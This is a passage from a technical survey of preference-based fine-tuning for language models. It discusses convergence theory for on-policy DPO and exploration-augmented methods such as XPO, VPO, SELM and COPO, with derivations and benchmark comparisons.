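| 1 | 3 | 403 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.057 |

If all three batches came from the starting policy, the same formula would give a distance of 0.58. Reducing it to 0.057 would take about 300 batches.

Kim and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any offline method, which samples only from the starting policy, needs at least on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ labels to get within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta^\star$, where $R$ is the largest possible starting distance. On-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch of order $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C(R)$, whichever is larger. With $R = 5$, $C(R) = 22{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 220 million labels offline and about 1.6 million on-policy, ignoring constants and other factors. If $C(R)$ were only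 25, offline learning would need 250,000 labels and on-policy sampling would have no advantage. This agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' finding about data that already contain the best responses.

The result assumes that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that the policy class contains the ideal policy, and that every round minimizes the DPO loss exactly. It also requires the ideal policy's responses to vary in every feature direction, and coverage not to change too abruptly with distance. The comparison in the previous paragraph further assumes that $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which keeps the rewards bounded.

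The theorem also requires a minimum batch size, which is very large because of the constants in the proof. With 10 features, the most favourable feature variation, $\beta = 1/R$ and a target of halving the distance each round, the formula gives a minimum of more than 30 million times $C(R)$ labels per batch. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for the amount of data required. It may help explain why Phi-2 didn't benefit from its own samples, since a first batch with too few informative pairs doesn't lead to a better second one.

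Under a slightly stronger condition on how quickly coverage improves, the batches can vary in size. Kim and colleagues recommend a large first batch, when coverage is worst, then progressively smaller ones, and a large final batch for precision.

Every schedule needs about $C(R)$ labels at the start. A proposed way to avoid this is to take half of each batch from a fixed set of prompts and responses chosen to vary in every feature direction. Two rounds are then enough, with on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels each, and coverage no longer appears in the bound. Choosing the set requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for everything a language model could write.

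## Adding deliberate exploration to direct alignment

Online DPO learns only from the responses it samples, so it can take a long time to sample its first informative pair. LPbRL, PbOP and the other optimistic algorithms avoid this delay by trying options whose reward could still be high, but their searches over policies are infeasible for a language model. In May 2024, three groups independently found that adding one term to the DPO loss has a similar effect.

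### How long passive sampling can take

Xie and colleagues demonstrate the problem using an example with two possible responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and an ordinary one with a reward of 1/2. The reference policy gives the good response with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is about once in 518 responses at $\beta = 0.02$. The learner chooses between the reference policy and the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, which gives the good response almost every time.

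Online DPO starts at the reference policy and samples two responses per round, so it usually gets the ordinary response twice. Comparing a response with itself is uninformative because the implicit reward gap is zero and the DPO loss is $\ln 2$ under every policy. The proof breaks this tie in favour of the reference policy, which is reasonable because the loss has zero gradient, so gradient descent would also stay there.

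According to Proposition 2.1, online DPO has a constant probability (about 37% in the proof) of staying at least 1/8 below the best possible objective value for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. In the example at $\beta = 0.02$, the shortfall is 0.37.

| $\beta$ | Good responses under the reference policy | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
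| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

The reference policy differs from row to row. Always giving the good response incurs a KL penalty of $\beta \log(1/p)$, where $p$ is that response's probability under the reference policy, and the construction keeps this penalty at 1/8. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes it worthwhile to learn rarer responses, which passive sampling takes longer to find. With a fixed reference policy, the time to find the good response wouldn't depend on $\beta$.

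The proposition requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.087, so it doesn't apply to the common setting of 0.1 when rewards are this small. But only the size of $\beta$ relative to the rewards matters, so with rewards of 10 and 5, $\beta = 0.1$ gives the same wait as $\beta = 0.01$ in the table.

### Why on-policy DPO can still converge fast

Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO converges in a few rounds. This does not contradict Proposition 2.1, because each of their rounds uses a large batch of pairs, while each round in the proposition uses a single pair. Their theorem requires every batch to be at least as large as the worst coverage constant, and a batch of that size is meant to contain enough informative pairs from the start.

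At $\beta = 0.02$, a batch of 2,590 pairs from the reference policy would include about ten with a good response, and the learner could move away from the reference policy after one round. At $\beta = 0.01$, the batch would need 1.3 million pairs to include ten with a good response. Kim and colleagues also assume that the ideal policy's responses vary in every feature direction, but in the two-response problem they barely vary. At $\beta = 0.02$, the ideal policy gives the ordinary response once in 140 million draws.

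The two results are therefore compatible. Sampling from the current policy improves coverage quickly once the batches contain informative pairs, but it doesn't produce the first such pairs any sooner.

### XPO's extra term

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) is Xie and colleagues' modification of online DPO. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt $x$. Sample one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy.
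2. Have the judge choose between them, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
3. Choose the policy that minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right),$$

where both sums run over all rounds so far. After the last round, XPO returns the best policy it has found, which it can identify with validation data.

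The first sum, weighted by $\alpha$, is the exploration term. It is lower when the policy assigns less probability to the reference policy's responses. The second sum is the DPO loss.

In the two-response problem, this term breaks the tie after one uninformative pair. At $\beta = 0.02$, the ordinary response has a log-probability of about $-0.002$ under the reference policy and $-18.75$ under the ideal policy, so any positive $\alpha$ selects the ideal policy. The next pair then compares a good response with an ordinary one.

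Later labels can correct the choice if the rare response is bad. Suppose its reward is 1/2 *lower* than the ordinary one's, and $\alpha = 0.001$. Each round adds about 0.019 in favour of the policy that prefers the rare response, while each comparison of the two responses adds 0.092, on average, against it. The learner then switches back and forth, trying the rare response in about a fifth of the rounds. In the theorem for XPO, $\alpha$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so a longer run tries the rare response in a smaller share of its rounds.

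### Why this is optimism

The derivation of DPO explains why the term works. For a reward function $r$, the highest achievable value of the KL-regularised objective on prompt $x$ is $V(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$. Rearranging DPO's formula for the reward gives, for every response $y$,

$$V(x) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Comparisons leave one constant per prompt undetermined, so we can set the average reward of the reference policy's responses to zero. Averaging both sides over those responses then leaves

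$$V(x) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A policy that gives typical responses a low probability therefore encodes a reward function under which much better responses exist. In the two-response problem at $\beta = 0.02$, the reference policy encodes $V = 0$ and the ideal policy $V = 0.37$. Among policies that explain the labels about equally well, XPO favours the one with the highest $V$. Wang and colleagues' P-OMLE applies the same principle, but it keeps a set of plausible models and searches for the best policy under each. XPO doesn't need that search because every policy is already the best one for its own implicit reward.

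A known weakness of DPO is that its loss on a fixed dataset allows probability to drift to unlabelled responses, as in Song and colleagues' three-response example. XPO moves probability to such responses on purpose. This is much safer online, because the policy then samples them and the judge labels them.

Xie and colleagues report that drawing both responses in each pair from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring properly when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses. In their proof, the second response can come from any fixed policy, and they also describe a version that draws it from a randomly chosen earlier policy.

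### What DPO learns about single tokens

Most theory for language models treats a whole response as one action, but Xie and colleagues' proof works token by token. It uses a version of the Bellman equation that includes the KL penalty:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with that token added. The ideal policy satisfies

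$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

When we add this up over a response, the values of the intermediate texts cancel, leaving the response's total reward minus the value of the prompt. For any other policy, the sum also contains the errors that its implied $Q$-function makes in the Bellman equation. Fitting the DPO loss to comparisons of whole responses therefore reduces these errors indirectly, which Xie and colleagues call implicit $Q^\star$-approximation. Rafailov and colleagues had made the same observation about DPO for language models earlier in 2024, without considering exploration.

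In a simple example, responses have two tokens, each A or B, $\beta = 1$, and the reference policy gives all four responses equally often. The reward is $\ln 3$ for AA and zero for the others. The ideal policy then gives AA half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, so it starts with A two thirds of the time. These odds of 2 to 1 mean that starting with A is worth $\ln 2$ more than starting with B. DPO can learn this difference without any comparisons of single tokens. Xu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that comparisons allow no unbiased estimate of $Q$, but the policy needs only the differences between actions, which comparisons are enough to determine here.

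The cancellation requires deterministic transitions. If the next state were random, a trajectory could do well by luck, and the formula would not separate that luck from the effect of the actions. XPO's guarantee therefore covers language models and other deterministic tasks, even when the learner doesn't know the transitions in advance, but not the random environments that PEPS and PR-LSVI can handle.

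### Coverability and the guarantee

Guarantees for passive methods depend on how well the reference policy covers good responses. XPO's depends on the coverability coefficient, which asks how well the best possible sampling distribution $\mu$ would cover them:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \min_\mu \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\max_\tau \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration and $d^\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that $\pi$ produces trajectory $\tau$. The learner doesn't need to know $\mu$. In the two-response problem, a $\mu$ that gives each response half the time achieves a coefficient of at most 2. The reference policy's own coverage coefficient is 518 at $\beta = 0.02$ and 268,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

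Leaving out constants and most logarithms, XPO's shortfall in the KL-regularised objective after $T$ labelled pairs is at most

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\log|\Pi|}{T}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ limits the total reward, and $V_{\max}$ limits the size of the implicit reward. The bound contains no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. In the two-response problem, it gives about 9,000 pairs for a shortfall of 1/8, whatever the value of $\beta$. That is far more than the 259 rounds of Proposition 2.1 at $\beta = 0.02$, but far fewer than the 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

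A small coverability coefficient is an assumption about the policy class. If the class contains a policy for every possible response, no single distribution can cover them all well, and the coefficient equals the number of possible responses, which is $10^{470}$ for responses of 100 tokens. Real language models give related responses related probabilities, so their coefficient should be smaller, but Xie and colleagues don't estimate it for any model. They also prove a more general bound using a complexity measure closely related to the eluder coefficient of Ye and colleagues.

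The number of labels grows with the square of the exponential factor, $e^{4R_{\max}}$, while APO's label count grows only in proportion to $\kappa$, which is roughly $e^{R_{\max}}$. In a linear problem with 10 features and a target shortfall of 0.1, XPO's bound compares with that of RPO, the method with random noise, as follows:

| Largest total reward | RPO, $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | XPO, $R_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
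|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 550,000 |
| 5 | 15 million | 120 trillion |

In return, XPO lifts several restrictions of the older theory. It works with general policy classes instead of tables or linear features, it doesn't search over pairs of policies, and the reference policy doesn't have to cover the good responses. It still assumes that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with a hidden reward and that the policy class contains the ideal policy. It also assumes that every round minimises the loss exactly, which is optimistic because the exploration term makes the loss non-convex.

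### The same term with either sign

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive nearly the same loss from a different starting point. Their method, VPO, fits a reward function to the labels but adds a preference for reward functions with a high or a low achievable value:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \big\{\ell(r) \mp \alpha\, J^\star(r)\big\}.$$

Here $\ell(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $J^\star(r)$ is $V(x)$ averaged over prompts. The minus sign makes the learner optimistic, for online training, and the plus sign makes it pessimistic, for training on a fixed dataset. VPO fixes the undetermined constant by setting the average reward to zero under a *calibration policy* that the designer chooses. Rewriting the loss in terms of the policy then gives the DPO loss plus a term that pushes the policy away from the calibration policy online and pulls it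 towards that policy offline.

The offline version is a practical form of FREEHAND. Cen and colleagues prove that it solves the same kind of worst-case problem, with a penalty in place of the hard limit on plausible rewards. If the preferred responses in the dataset come from the calibration policy, the extra term rewards the policy for keeping those responses likely, much like existing fixes for DPO.

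The sign also affects how hard the problem is to solve. $J^\star$ is convex in the reward, so adding it to the convex Bradley-Terry loss keeps the problem convex when rewards are linear. Subtracting it can make the problem non-convex, which is XPO's difficulty.

For linear rewards, online VPO has regret of order $e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{dT}$, leaving out a factor for how well the reference policy covers the calibration policy. $C$ limits the length of the reward weight vector. With $C = 1$, the exponential factor is about 160,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and $4\times10^{22}$ at $\beta = 0.02$, so the guarantee is weakest at small $\beta$, where Proposition 2.1 shows that passive sampling fails. Part of the reason may be that VPO draws both responses from the current policy, and such pairs don't directly measure how much better that policy is than the calibration policy.

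In a simulated problem with 10 options, VPO had slightly higher regret than a learner without the extra term for the first 100 rounds and lower regret afterwards, as one would expect if exploration lowers reward at first. On summarisation with a small PaLM 2 model, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's before overtaking it. The offline version of VPO maintained its accuracy on school science questions, while DPO's fell after 1,000 training steps.

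Shenao Zhang and colleagues introduced the third method from May 2024, SELM, in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. SELM also includes the highest achievable value in the objective for fitting the reward. Cen and colleagues interpret both SELM and XPO as VPO with other calibration policies. *Self-Exploring Language Models* reports experiments but gives no guarantee on the number of samples needed.

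### Counting what the model has already tried

The exploration terms in XPO, VPO and SELM depend on the probabilities the model assigns to responses, not on how often similar responses have already appeared. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore return to an explicit measure of uncertainty in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. For linear rewards, they add a bonus to a policy's estimated value, and this bonus grows with the uncertainty about the policy's average features. They prove a regret bound of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, the same order as LPbRL's bound with known transitions.

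For a table of unrelated responses, the paper replaces this bonus with $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of times a response has appeared and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The two bonuses are equal only for a policy that always gives the same response, although the paper presents them as equal without this condition. If a policy divides its probability equally between two equally familiar responses, the count formula gives a bonus about 40% too large. Counts also ignore which responses the judge compared with each other, which affects the uncertainty in the theorem. The count bonus is therefore a heuristic motivated by the theorem.

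Exact counts would be useless for a language model anyway, since it rarely writes the same long response twice. The practical algorithm, COPO, estimates them with a technique called a coin-flipping network:

1. Each time a response appears, attach a fresh list of random labels to it, each $+1$ or $-1$.
2. Train a small network to predict the labels from the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response.
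3. Square the network's outputs and average them. The result estimates $1/N$.

If a response has appeared once, the best prediction is its own labels, whose squares are all 1. If it has appeared four times, the best prediction is the average of four random labels, whose square is 1/4 on average, so the bonus is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. Because the network works on representations, a response that resembles many earlier ones also tends to get a small bonus.

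COPO adds this bonus, averaged over the current policy's responses, to the DPO objective. In each of three rounds, the model generates one new response per prompt, and the preference model PairRM ranks it with two existing responses. COPO trains on the best and the worst of the three.

### Comparing with a stronger opponent

XPO always compares responses from the current policy with responses from the reference policy, and these comparisons become less informative as the current policy improves. Good responses end up beating the reference nearly every time, as they do against the random opponents in AE-Borda, so telling them apart this way takes far more labels than comparing them with each other.

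Mingyu Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use this to remove the exponential factor. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, bases its exploration bonus on the chance of winning instead of on reward, and it replaces the opponent in stages with better policies it has found. Reward gaps against a strong opponent are small, and the logistic curve is steep there, so the number of labels needed grows only polynomially with the reward range. The exponential dependence therefore comes from which responses the learner compares, although Xie and colleagues had called it intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

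### Starting from old comparisons

Developers often have a preference dataset before online training begins. XPO keeps its guarantee if the learner adds comparisons from the reference policy or another fixed policy, but its bound doesn't show how many new labels these comparisons save.

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose et al., 2024) combines a fixed dataset with online exploration and proves that the combination needs fewer samples than either source alone. The dataset no longer has to cover the best policy fully, because exploration can fill the gaps, and the learner doesn't need new labels for questions that the dataset already answers. If old comparisons have established how much people care about spelling, for example, new ones can focus on tone. (The method is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO, which adds unlabelled samples to DPO.)

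### How much exploration has helped so far

The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three rounds of training and another model as the judge. The table shows each method's percentage-point lead over iterative DPO in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The SELM figures come from Bai and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Starting model | Lead after round 1 | Lead after round 3 |
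|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B, supervised training only | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| COPO | Zephyr-7B | +5.9 | +4.7 |
| COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.8 | +2.4 |

Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with another random seed can change the win rate by 3 to 4 points. Only COPO's lead on Zephyr is clearly larger than that.

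In the first round, the new responses come from the starting model, before any exploration term has influenced it, so better data can explain a lead only from the second round on. XPO and SELM show that pattern. COPO has its full lead after the first round and doesn't extend it, so its advantage probably comes more from the extra term's effect on training, or from some other difference in the setup, than from the responses it discovers. VPO's early lead disappears by the third round.

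XPO's experiment also departs from its theory. It sampled both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn against when $\beta$ is small, and it used $\beta = 0.1$. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each response's log-probability has magnitude $\beta/2 = 0.05$, which is 5,000 times that of the exploration term. The exploration term may still matter, because it lowers the log-probabilities of both responses together, and the DPO loss does not change when both fall by the same amount. But showing that the term caused the lead would require a run without it under several seeds.

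The gains on other benchmarks are similar in size. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO 24.9. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO's score fell from 77.8% after the first round to 72.9% after the third, while XPO's fell from 76.6% to 76.0%.

A simpler method does about as well in the same setting. Dong and colleagues trained the same starting model by sampling eight responses per prompt and using the best and worst as the pair. Their final model scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 29.4% for XPO, but only 23.1 on Arena-Hard. Their training generated four times as many responses as XPO's, so XPO may be more efficient.

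COPO's results are sensitive to the weight of its bonus. With Llama-3, a weight of 0.1 gave a final win rate of 35.5%, while 0.01 gave 33.8%, close to DPO's 33.2%. With Zephyr, responses became longer in the last round and the length-controlled win rate fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages longer responses because they are more likely to differ from everything the model has written before.
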